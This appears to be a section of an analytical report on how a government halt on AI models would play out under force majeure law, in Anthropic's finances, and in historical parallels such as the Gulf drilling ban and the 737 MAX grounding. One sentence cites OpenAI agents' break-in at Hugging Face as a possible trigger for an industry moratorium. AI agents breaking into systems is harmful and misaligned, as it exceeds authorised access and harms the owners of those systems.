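A future halt is easier to foresee after June, but how much this matters depends on the contract. Under the default doctrines it matters a great deal, at least in New York, where *Kel Kim* limits the excuse to events that a party could not have foreseen or guarded against. In the Gap case, the lease mentioned government controls during a public emergency, and the judge treated this as proof that the parties had foreseen a forced closure. Yet the provision only gave Gap more time to correct certain defaults and did not excuse the rent. A clause that names government orders but keeps payments due can therefore be worse for the payer than no clause, because it also weakens the default excuses. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave has a clause of this kind.

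Judges have read general words in a clause, such as "causes beyond its control", as covering only unforeseen events. The court in *Eastern* followed that rule but held that events the parties had listed were covered even if they were foreseeable, because a party that bargained for protection against government priorities should get it. The manufacturer and distributor in the radio case had added their clause because they already doubted that sales to Iran could last, and the manufacturer still won. These rulings support Spencer Fane's advice to name government orders in AI contracts.

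Judges look at what the parties knew when they made the contract. Anthropic's deal with Amazon predates the June halt, so a party could at least argue that the halt was a surprise. That argument is much weaker for the SpaceX agreements, which the two companies were still amending in October. A judge could ask why the parties did not address a halt in an amendment made after June.

The test is not always this strict. Commentary on the Restatement allows that parties can foresee an event and still assume it will not happen, because they may have thought it too minor to bargain over. Even in New York, one judge in December 2020 refused to decide a tenant's case without a trial because the parties disagreed about what had been foreseeable. The New York decision *A/R Retail LLC v Hugo Boss Retail, Inc* mentions a large number of such disputes between landlords and shops, so some variation is unsurprising.

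A party could also argue that the June halt, which lasted 18 days and affected one developer, did not make a year-long ban on a whole class of models foreseeable. Judges may reject that argument, because the mention of emergency controls in Gap's lease was enough to make the event foreseeable, even though the lease did not mention a pandemic. The bills now before Congress also make a longer halt easier to foresee.

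### Halts that reach further than their wording

The June letter forbade service to foreign nationals, so a French customer's claim against Anthropic would fail for the reasons already given. But an American customer could blame the company's own decision to cut off everyone.

Several decisions would help Anthropic justify the first days of its shutdown, because the courts gave some leeway to companies that acted sensibly under pressure. Phillips postponed its auction two days before the governor's order, and the Second Circuit did not object because the sale would have become illegal anyway. In 1917 the Supreme Court excused a shipowner whose vessel turned back just before war broke out, holding that the ship did not have to wait for the danger to become official. The radio manufacturer gave up all its sales to Iran, although officials had been reviewing only one model.

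*Hitz*, however, supports narrowing the excuse as time passes. The restaurant had to pay rent for the part of its business that was still legal, which was takeaway food. The developer's equivalent would be serving verified Americans. How soon a judge would expect this depends on the customer. A company whose 40 named employees log in directly could prove their nationality within a week or so. A software platform that passes on requests from thousands of strangers might never be able to do this, so the developer would keep its excuse for much longer.

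The wording of the clause also matters, because "prevent" is stricter than "hinder" or "delay". Withers' *Force majeure and the Iran conflict* describes companies weighing the same problem over port restrictions, insurers' limits and sanctions-compliance measures, which can obstruct a shipment without clearly forbidding it. A vendor whose clause covers only orders that prevent performance would be safest asking the government in writing whether it could keep serving verified Americans. A refusal would settle whether the order caused the vendor's nonperformance, and permission would let the vendor restore part of the service.

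## Company accounts: how long an AI firm could carry a halt

If judges hold a halted developer to its computing contracts, as the coal and Gap decisions suggest they would, the developer must keep paying out of its own cash. How long it could do so is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its public prospectus, filed on 26 October, left several figures blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) supplied most of them on 2 November, and another amendment updated the totals on 10 November.

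### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in a 10 November count, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The cumulative total reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Because a company fails when it cannot pay its current bills, the $70.7 billion matters far more than the full total in a halt of a few months.

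Several other totals appeared in the press within six weeks:

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Planned spending with six partners, from a draft prospectus |
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud capacity from six suppliers |
| $750 billion | 26 October | The same cloud capacity plus leased chips |
| $320 billion | 2 November | The prospectus's table of contractual obligations |
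| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic's own total, updated |

Reporters added up Anthropic's compute deals themselves in October because the company had left its own total blank. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*) counted $475 billion in deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. That sum appears to include the full $120.5 billion SpaceX deal, although Anthropic can leave it at 90 days' notice. With leased chips, Kahn's total rose to as much as $750 billion.

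The company's own total is larger because it covers every purchase and lease, including smaller ones that no reporter had listed. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the table of contractual obligations in the same document adds up to only about $320 billion. The difference probably consists mostly of contracts that Anthropic can still cancel and leases that haven't started, which American accounting rules keep off the balance sheet until the supplier hands over the equipment.

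Even the $900.9 billion is an imprecise measure of what Anthropic must pay. About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approvals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). But Anthropic also left out $150 billion to $175 billion of expected purchases that have no fixed price, mostly for Google chips it expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

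These obligations are also very new. The part Anthropic classes as purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A halt in late 2025 would have hit the company when it had far smaller obligations, but also far less revenue.

### What it has to pay with

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had a similar sum in June, when Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

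The public share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount on record. About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Together with the September cash, that makes about $237 billion.

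The company could also draw on bank credit lines. UA.News reports that the company had a total of $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines in September, so the lines are worth roughly $15 billion. The estimates below leave them out because banks may be able to refuse to lend to a borrower whose main product has just become illegal to sell.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The net loss is a poor guide to how long its cash would last, because most of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic has borrowed through notes that investors can convert into shares, and when the shares become more valuable, the accounts show a larger debt even though no money has moved. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $567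 million after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

Much of Anthropic's revenue could disappear quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers may cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

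Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices for signing multi-year deals with minimum payments they cannot cancel. Under most vendors' standard terms, those payments would continue during a halt.

### The formula

Two lines of arithmetic give a rough answer:

monthly gap = fixed payments + other cash costs − surviving revenue

months of survival = cash ÷ monthly gap

Fixed payments are those the company owes whether or not it can sell anything. Surviving revenue is what still comes in during the halt. The scenarios below use these inputs:

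| Input | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payments | $5.9 billion a month | Reported: $70.7 billion for the year. Assumed: the same amount each month, all of it unavoidable |
| Other cash costs | $1.5 billion a month | Estimated from third-quarter results. Assumed: no cuts during a halt |
| Revenue before the halt | $5.7 billion a month | Reported: $16.96 billion for the quarter. Assumed: no growth |
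| Cash | $237 billion | Reported September cash plus expected proceeds of the share sales. Assumed: no change since then |

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 15%, which implies adjusted costs of about $14.4 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure at about $10 billion, which leaves $4.4 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else. That estimate is too low in that it ignores pay in shares, although Anthropic has to spend cash on the related taxes, and too high in that it includes fees to cloud companies for reselling Claude, which would shrink along with sales.

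The formula produces a gap of about $1.7 billion a month even without a halt, because it compares last quarter's revenue with next year's payments for capacity that Anthropic ordered in expectation of growth. To cover everything, Anthropic would need revenue of about $89 billion a year. By the end of October its annualised revenue, a projection from the most recent weeks of sales, had reached $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The company may therefore close the gap soon if nothing interrupts its growth.

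### Three halts

In the first scenario, the government withdraws one new model for three weeks, much as it did in June. If the model brings in 30% of revenue and customers move half of that spending to Anthropic's other models, Anthropic would lose about $0.6 billion, or roughly three days' revenue. Both percentages are assumptions, and they are harsher than the June case, when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

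In the second scenario, regulators allow no new releases for six months, but existing models stay on sale. Revenue would not collapse, but rivals' newer models would draw customers away, though nobody knows how fast. Anthropic would lose about $10 billion over the half-year if its revenue shrank by 10% a month, and about $5.5 billion if it shrank by 5% a month. The 10% assumption is severe, because although Thezvi blamed better competing models for slower growth in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half. An industry-wide freeze would probably cost less still, because American rivals would have nothing newer to offer.

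In the third, every Anthropic service stops for three months and no customer pays, so the company loses its entire quarterly revenue of about $17 billion. Over the same period, nearly $18 billion of commitments falls due and other costs come to $4.5 billion.

| | One model, three weeks | No releases, six months | All services, three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payments | $4.1 billion | $35.4 billion | $17.7 billion |
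| Other cash costs (estimated) | $1.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Surviving revenue (assumed) | $3.3 billion | $23.8 billion | $0 |
| Gap during the halt | $1.8 billion | $20.5 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Gap over the same period with no halt | $1.2 billion | $10.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Share of cash used | 0.8% | 9% | 9% |

Anthropic could pay for any of the three. The freeze on releases uses almost as much cash as the complete stop, so a mild halt that lasts twice as long can cost a developer about as much as a drastic one. The mild halt would look less alarming to outsiders because customers would still have a working product.

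The shortfall would continue after the halt ended, because customers who had rebuilt their products on another model during a three-month stop would have little reason to switch back. If revenue recovered to 60% of its pre-halt level and stayed there for a year (again an assumption), Anthropic would run short by about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion over the year, more than twice the cost of the halt. The release freeze would leave a similar problem, because revenue would have fallen to about $3 billion a month by the sixth month of the freeze.

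### How long a complete stop could last

In a total halt, Anthropic's $237 billion in cash would last about 25 months. It would last 32 months if the gap stayed at $7.4 billion a month, but Anthropic's payments rise in the second year. The $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 averages $9.8 billion a month. Without the November share sales, the cash would have lasted about 16 months.

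Anthropic could make its money last longer by leaving the SpaceX deal, which should cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Leaving requires 90 days' notice, so it would be nearly useless in a three-month halt. In a longer halt, it could let the company last a little under three years, if the published commitments include those payments in full.

All this assumes a halt that starts in late 2026, soon after the largest share sale in history. A later halt would be more dangerous. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic had spent its reserves on growth by 2029 and then lost a quarter's revenue, it would owe nearly $26 billion on those deals for that quarter.

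Anthropic has to order capacity long before it knows what customers will buy. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to limit this risk by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This protects it against disappointing sales, but much less against a total halt, which would cut sales to zero regardless of demand.

### Developers and suppliers with less to show

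We can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, because it has filed for a listing only confidentially, and Altman has said that the listing won't come this year. Tangermann's *OpenAI in Shambles as IPO Looms*, an unfriendly summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure over four years and a funding round earlier in 2026 that raised $122 billion. If OpenAI had all $122 billion in the bank and no revenue, it could cover less than ten months of the planned spending, which averages $12.5 billion a month. OpenAI could cut planned spending more easily than contracted spending, but the public doesn't know how much of the $600 billion is under contract. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly warned colleagues that the company might be unable to afford future computing contracts unless growth sped up, and a halt would slow growth.

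In October 2025 Oracle, a cloud company that supplies AI firms, was close to completing a $38 billion deal for two data centres to run OpenAI's models, according to Chivers (2025), in *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*. Oracle has other businesses to fall back on, but a data centre designed for one customer's models earns nothing during a halt unless that customer keeps paying or another moves in.

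CoreWeave's accounts are more informative about the middle of the chain. If a halt made the customer that provides 45% of CoreWeave's revenue stop paying, CoreWeave would have to survive on a much smaller financial cushion than Anthropic's, even though the regulator had ordered the halt against another company.

### Where the loss goes next

As long as Anthropic has cash and honours its contracts, it absorbs most of the loss, but some of the loss reaches other companies even then.

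Cloud providers would lose resale income at once. In 2025 they collected about 16 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Claude through their platforms, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through those platforms. At the same rates, a three-month halt would cost Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined $1.3 billion or so, a small sum for companies of their size. SpaceX has more to lose, because Anthropic can end its contract by giving notice. Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts come to about $86 billion, are much smaller than the other suppliers and would find a missed payment harder to absorb.

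A halt would affect Broadcom before any default. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may give Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover certain quarterly lease payments, UA.News reports. Anthropic could therefore save cash by paying part of its rent in notes, and so survive longer than the formula suggests. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, which a long halt would make likely. In that case Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would leave it with a larger stake in the halted company instead of the money it had expected.

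If Anthropic defaulted, the lenders behind its leased chips would turn to Broadcom, which guaranteed much of the debt. About $43.5 billion of the $63 billion chip financing from October is senior debt, which gets paid first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's guarantee on that deal could cost it up to about $43 billion, so the senior lenders would recover most of their money even if the chips sold for very little. The other $19.5 billion or so would take the first losses. Broadcom also guaranteed up to $29 billion of an earlier $35 billion financing, so it could owe up to about $72 billion on the two deals. The rating agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it signed several such deals in a short time.

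The chips might well sell at a low price. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that the specialised chips Broadcom makes for Google are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Google could probably use them itself, unless the halt covered its models too.

Some landlords are still building the data centres they have leased to AI firms. TeraWulf has a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a campus of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it is due to hand over during 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a halt came in early 2027, TeraWulf would have construction bills to pay and no rent yet from the campus.

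### What the accounts leave out

Much of what Anthropic owes depends on deliveries like that one. The prospectus gives totals by period, but no monthly schedule and no breakdown of which payments start only when a supplier switches on new capacity. If a quarter of next year's payments were for capacity that arrived late, which is purely an assumption, the gap in a three-month total halt would fall from $22.2 billion to about $17.8 billion. Payments probably also rise over the year as new capacity opens, so an average month would understate the bills in later months.

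New funding could also slow. Google and AMD tie part of the money they have promised Anthropic to its lease obligations or to their equipment going into service, and Amazon's loans depend on capacity targets. A halt that delayed construction would therefore reduce both what Anthropic owes and what it can raise, and the published figures don't show which effect would be larger.

The accounts also can't show how much Anthropic would cut its costs during a halt. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity because demand had exceeded what it had booked. A halted company would stop these purchases immediately. It could also hire fewer people or postpone training, though postponing training would leave it with older models to sell when the halt ended.

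Renegotiation is the largest unknown. Amazon and several other suppliers have stakes in Anthropic to protect. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all sell it chips or computing capacity, and all bought shares in the $26 billion private sale. Google and Nvidia put in $10 billion each. The banks that lent against the chips were not among the buyers, so they would have less reason to be patient.

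## Comparable cases: halted industries and who paid

Creditors and customers in other industries have had to decide how patient to be with a firm that the government has halted. Four well-documented cases are the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, the pandemic closures in the United States, and Germany's exit from nuclear power. Because they were chosen for their different outcomes, they cannot show how often governments pay, but they do show what tended to accompany payment. The questions for each are who ordered the halt, how long it lasted, whether it released anyone from a contract, who bore the loss, and whether public money followed.

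### The drilling ban

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working on a BP well, exploded and killed 11 workers. Oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells, most of them unconnected to BP. It didn't affect the 591 deepwater wells already producing, according to a US government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). The ban resembled a freeze on new AI models more than a shutdown of existing services, because the industry kept its current income and lost some of its future output.

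Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued with about 40 other companies and won an injunction on 22 June. The trial judge could find no connection between the department's findings and the breadth of the ban (Feldman, 2010, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*). Salazar claimed in his report that seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them disagreed with the blanket ban, which officials had added after the review. Feldman also objected that Salazar had not considered suspending rigs one by one until each met the new safety rules.

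Almost no one resumed drilling after the injunction. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), the opinion in a later appeal, recounts that six days after the ruling an Interior official told companies at a meeting that a new moratorium was coming. One of those present took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar replaced the original moratorium with one that had the same scope and a fuller explanation. Feldman later held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed him because his injunction had not forbidden a new moratorium.

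A developer that defeated a badly explained halt in court could likewise face a better explained one within three weeks. If the halt were imposed through export controls, the developer might not win even the first case, because Hornbeck won under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export controls are exempt.

Salazar lifted the ban on 12 October, after four and a half months, but officials were slow to resume issuing permits, and approvals did not return to their earlier level until late 2011. For a company waiting to drill, the halt could last about four times as long as the formal ban. An understaffed AI licensing office could prolong a moratorium in the same way.

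### Rigs that could not drill

Oil companies rent deepwater rigs by the day under contracts that run for years. During the ban they owed rent for equipment they could not use as planned, much like a developer with reserved chips and a halted model. Several turned to their force majeure clauses. The rig owner Noble Corporation announced on 4 June that its customer Anadarko regarded the ban as a force majeure event and would probably try to end its contract for the Noble Amos Runner. Anadarko invoked the clause on three of its four Gulf rigs, according to Rigzone's *Tapering Utilization in Gulf of Mexico Likely*, while a smaller company, Cobalt, used its clause at a cost of $15 million.

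Norway's Statoil sent similar notices on two rigs. One of them cost $482,000 a day until October 2013, so about $580 million of rent was at stake. Baskin (2010), a Dow Jones reporter, noted that a company declaring force majeure typically pays close to the full rent for several weeks. The clause therefore let customers out only after a delay, and an 18-day halt would probably have ended before the clause saved them much.

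Noble disputed Anadarko's notice, and Anadarko asked a federal court to cancel the contract (Vanderford 2010, *Anadarko Says Drill Freeze Should End Rig Contract*). They settled the $100 million dispute in May 2012, 19 months after the ban ended (Hawkins 2012, *Anadarko, Noble Settle $100M Post-Spill Rig Contract Fight*). The settlement left no final ruling on whether the ban had excused Anadarko.

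Noble and another customer avoided a lawsuit. NS Energy reported that they put the rig Clyde Boudreaux on standby and agreed to negotiate a new contract afterwards, at $397,500 a day, for the time that had remained on the old one. A developer and a cloud provider could likewise suspend their contract during a halt and add the lost months at the end. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, while a drilling rig is worth about the same a year later, so the provider would want a higher price or newer chips in return.

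Other companies paid, including Black Elk, a small oil producer that said it and its partners had to keep paying the daily rate for a rig that never drilled their wells. English judges ruled that a later drilling moratorium off Ghana did not excuse a customer from its rig contract, according to *Risky Business?* (Kangisser and Larrington, 2018), an account by the rig owner's lawyers. A developer that could still use its chips would usually have a weaker excuse than any of these companies.

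### Whether BP had to pay

BP was the obvious party to blame because its well had caused the spill. It agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and separately gave $100 million for unemployed rig workers, according to a White House fact sheet kept by the American Presidency Project. BP called the $100 million a voluntary donation. Claims Journal's *Not Many Applicants for BP Gulf Rig Worker Fund* (2010) reported that, with nine days left to apply, only 356 people had asked for grants of $3,000 to $30,000, although organisers had expected up to 9,000. Many employers had kept their crews on during the ban.

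Six suppliers sued BP over the moratorium under the Oil Pollution Act, which makes a polluter pay for lost profits that result from a spill. One of them, the drilling contractor Seahawk, had gone bankrupt in February 2011 and blamed the moratorium and slow permits. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed their claims in *In Re* (2016). He accepted that the government would not have imposed the moratorium without the spill. But officials had imposed it to prevent accidents at other wells, so he attributed the losses to the perceived danger of those wells and not to BP's oil. He distinguished a case in which the Coast Guard had closed a river to clean up a spill, because that closure dealt with the defendant's own oil. The federal fund for oil spills had already refused claims over the moratorium for much the same reason.

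Lawyers for the companies said the ruling affected thousands of similar claims worth billions of dollars, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Kanner (2017) argues in *More Than Seals and Sea Otters* that Barbier read the statute too narrowly, because Congress wanted polluters to pay for a wide range of losses. He adds that BP had anticipated in its own risk documents that a disaster could threaten drilling generally. Kanner's argument favors Louisiana, which he had represented in the litigation, but his point about foreseeability is fair.

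The ruling matters for AI because one lab's accident could lead to a halt on every lab. If Congress had responded to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face with a moratorium on every frontier developer, Anthropic and Google might have wanted OpenAI to cover their losses. A similar claim failed in the Gulf, even under a statute written to make polluters pay, and no comparable statute covers AI accidents. Barbier also noted that the Gulf companies could cite no case in which a private party had paid for losses from a moratorium.

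The government paid the drilling companies nothing either. Two companies sued it for $684 million over the stricter rules that followed the spill, not the ban itself, and lost in 2014, according to Law360's *Century Exploration v. US*. Their lease had made them subject to future regulations under the offshore drilling statute, so they had already accepted the risk of such changes, according to the summary in Justia's *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2014).

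Congress was under little pressure to help. In its report, the government estimated that the ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The oil industry's lobby group promoted a forecast of more than 19,500 in API's *New Study* (2010). Each side had a reason to favour its own number, but early data fitted the government's better. By mid-September, only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits that they attributed to the ban. Those figures exclude the self-employed, and clean-up work on the spill hid some losses. The government also expected small businesses to suffer most.

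### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, Europe followed, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

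Boeing first hoped its aircraft would return to service within months. Its main repair was a software update, which seems similar to the new classifier that ended Anthropic's halt. But regulators widened their review to other parts of the aircraft and to pilot training, and they no longer trusted the company's assurances. A halt over a specific fault can last a long time if the regulator starts to doubt the developer as well as the product.

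The grounding order stopped airlines from flying the 737 MAX and Boeing from delivering new ones. Boeing's own design had caused the delay, so it could hardly blame regulators, and it compensated its customers. By January 2020 it estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including about $8.3 billion for airlines, partly as discounts and services rather than cash. Southwest, the biggest operator of the MAX, calculated that the grounding had cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million. It reached a partial settlement with Boeing in December 2019 and shared $125 million of the money with its employees.

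In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive American regulators about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Of that, $1.77 billion was for airlines. Suppliers fared worse than airlines because Boeing stopped building the MAX from January to May 2020. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the plane's fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020.

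Boeing borrowed from banks to get through the first year of the grounding and did not get a government rescue. It sought public help only when the pandemic stopped airlines from buying planes. In March 2020 it asked for at least $60 billion in public and private support for the aerospace industry, including loan guarantees. Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies important to national security, and most observers assumed lawmakers had Boeing in mind. The law required the Treasury to seek shares or similar rights in return for these loans. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company would look at other options if the government insisted on a stake.

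On 30 April Boeing raised $25 billion by selling bonds and announced that it would not take the aid. The money came from private lenders, but Boeing benefited from the Federal Reserve's promise five weeks earlier to buy corporate bonds, which had calmed a market that had nearly stopped working.

An order against one AI model over a fault in its safeguards would resemble the MAX grounding more than the drilling ban, because customers could switch to older models, as airlines switched to older aircraft. But Boeing sells to a few hundred airlines and leasing companies, and the large ones could demand compensation as a condition of future orders. Most of an AI vendor's customers are bound by its standard terms and would probably bear the kind of losses that Boeing absorbed for its airlines. The fault is also harder to establish for AI. Nobody disputed that the MAX had crashed twice, but Anthropic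 and the government disagreed about whether the hole in Fable 5's safeguards mattered.

### The pandemic closures

State governors ordered most of the American closures, beginning in March 2020. Some lasted a few weeks, and others ended and then returned. No order grounded domestic flights, but travel restrictions and fear of infection kept passengers away, and in April airlines carried about 95% fewer people than a year earlier. Courts seldom released tenants from their rent, so most of the relief had to come from legislatures.

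Two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, Congress passed an aid package of about $2 trillion, including $32 billion to keep airline workers on the payroll. Of that, $25 billion was for passenger airlines and the rest was for cargo carriers and contractors. Two later rounds brought the total approved for payroll to $63 billion.

The airlines had to spend the money on wages and benefits. They could not lay off workers or cut their pay without consent while the support lasted. They also had to limit executives' pay and stop paying dividends and buying back their own shares. Large airlines had to repay 30% of what they received above $100 million and give the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. When the first round's ban on layoffs expired in October 2020, American and United furloughed about 32,000 people, then recalled them after Congress approved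 more money in December.

Small businesses got far more through the Paycheck Protection Program. Banks made about $800 billion of government-guaranteed loans, mostly to firms with no more than 500 employees. A firm could borrow two and a half months of payroll, up to $10 million, and did not have to repay if it kept its staff and spent at least 60% of the money on wages. It could spend the rest on costs such as rent, so taxpayers paid some of the rent that judges had refused to excuse. The government forgave more than 90% of the lending.

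The program was fast but poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only about a quarter to a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Even in this emergency, the government did not cover everyone's losses. A separate $28.6 billion fund for restaurants, set up in 2021, ran out after paying roughly 101,000 of some 278,000 applicants.

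Payroll aid would do little for a halted AI developer. Anthropic's computing commitments cost about four times as much as all its other expenses, including wages. A grant based on headcount would keep its engineers employed, but the company would still run short of money to pay Google and Amazon for computing. Payroll aid would better suit Anthropic's business customers, particularly small software firms with products built on a halted model.

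### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and gave each reactor a fixed quantity of electricity it could still generate. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government imposed a three-month moratorium on the seven oldest German reactors. That summer parliament closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the others. The last three shut down in April 2023.

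The German utilities had done nothing wrong, and nothing about their reactors had changed. They litigated the three-month moratorium and the permanent exit separately. RWE challenged the temporary closure of its Biblis plant, and the courts held the order unlawful, partly because the authorities had not heard the company first. E.ON and EnBW obeyed similar orders and later claimed hundreds of millions of euros in damages, but regional courts rejected their claims in 2016 because they had not challenged the orders at the time. In June Anthropic also received an order without a hearing, and it complied and negotiated. American law has its own rules on such claims, but the German cases show that a firm can lose compensation by complying without a court challenge.

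In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the permanent exit was largely lawful and was not an expropriation, since the state had not acquired the reactors. However, it held that parliament owed the companies redress for any electricity from their 2002 allowances that they could no longer generate before their plants closed. Parliament also owed them redress for money they had spent on their reactors in reliance on the 2010 extension, in the four and a half months before the government changed its mind. The court allowed nothing for the extra years of operation that the extension had granted.

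Germany's parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, and the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall went back to court to challenge it. In 2020 the court held that the law was inadequate and had never properly taken effect. The government settled in March 2021, ten years after it ordered the nuclear phase-out, for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion, RWE €880 million, and EnBW and E.ON much smaller sums. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim before an international tribunal.

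The German case has little in common with the position of American developers in the ten days between the June 2026 executive order and the Commerce Department's letter. The German utilities had statutory allowances measured in units of electricity, which a court could multiply by a price. An executive order about voluntary reviews gives no one a right to sell a model, and ten days was too short for anyone to invest much in reliance on it. Germany's constitution also protects owners in ways that American takings doctrine does not. The German case would be more useful if Congress first licensed models for a fixed period and then cancelled the licences.

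### What went with public money

| Halt | Who ordered it | How long | Were contracts excused? | Who bore the loss | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling | US interior secretary | 4.5 months, then slow permits | Disputed, with some settlements | Oil companies, rig owners, suppliers | None for the companies |
| 737 MAX | Aviation regulators | 20 months in the US | No; Boeing paid airlines | Mostly Boeing, also airlines and suppliers | None for the grounding |
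| Pandemic closures | Mostly state governors | Weeks to months | Rarely | Businesses, workers, landlords, taxpayers | $63 billion approved for airline payrolls, about $800 billion in small-business loans |
| German nuclear exit | Federal government, then parliament | Permanent | Not the main dispute | Utilities, then partly taxpayers | About €2.4 billion |

Neither sector-wide losses nor a lack of fault was enough to bring public money. The drilling ban hit every company with a deepwater project in the Gulf, and the Treasury gave them nothing, though most had no more part in the spill than restaurants had in causing the pandemic. Being at fault did seem to count against a firm. Boeing covered its own losses when its planes were grounded, and it asked for help only after a crisis it had not caused.

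The pandemic and the drilling ban differ more clearly in the number of workers affected. American airlines employed about 750,000 people, and small businesses, spread across every congressional district, employed tens of millions. The drilling ban threatened perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 jobs along one coast, and employers kept many of those workers on. A frontier AI developer employs far fewer people than a big airline, so a halt on one firm would be more like the drilling ban. A long moratorium could put many more people out of work if data centre construction stopped and businesses that depend on the models had to close. Other businesses might rehire people to do work that AI had been doing, which has no equivalent in the other cases.

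Germany faced no jobs crisis, but it paid because its courts required it to. A legal claim brought a smaller sum much later, and only for losses that the state's earlier promises had helped to cause. American AI developers currently have no such promise, and the Gulf leases show that a government can easily reserve the right to change the rules when it writes the contract.

The comparison is least reliable on scale. Anthropic alone must pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, more than Congress approved for airline payrolls over three rounds. Germany's entire settlement would cover about two weeks of those payments. The airline money also went to hundreds of companies and reached workers directly, while money for a halted developer would mostly pass through to a handful of cloud and chip companies. Several of those suppliers could afford to wait for payment, unlike an airline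 mechanic or the owner of a closed restaurant.

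## Economic and political argument: whether AI firms would be rescued

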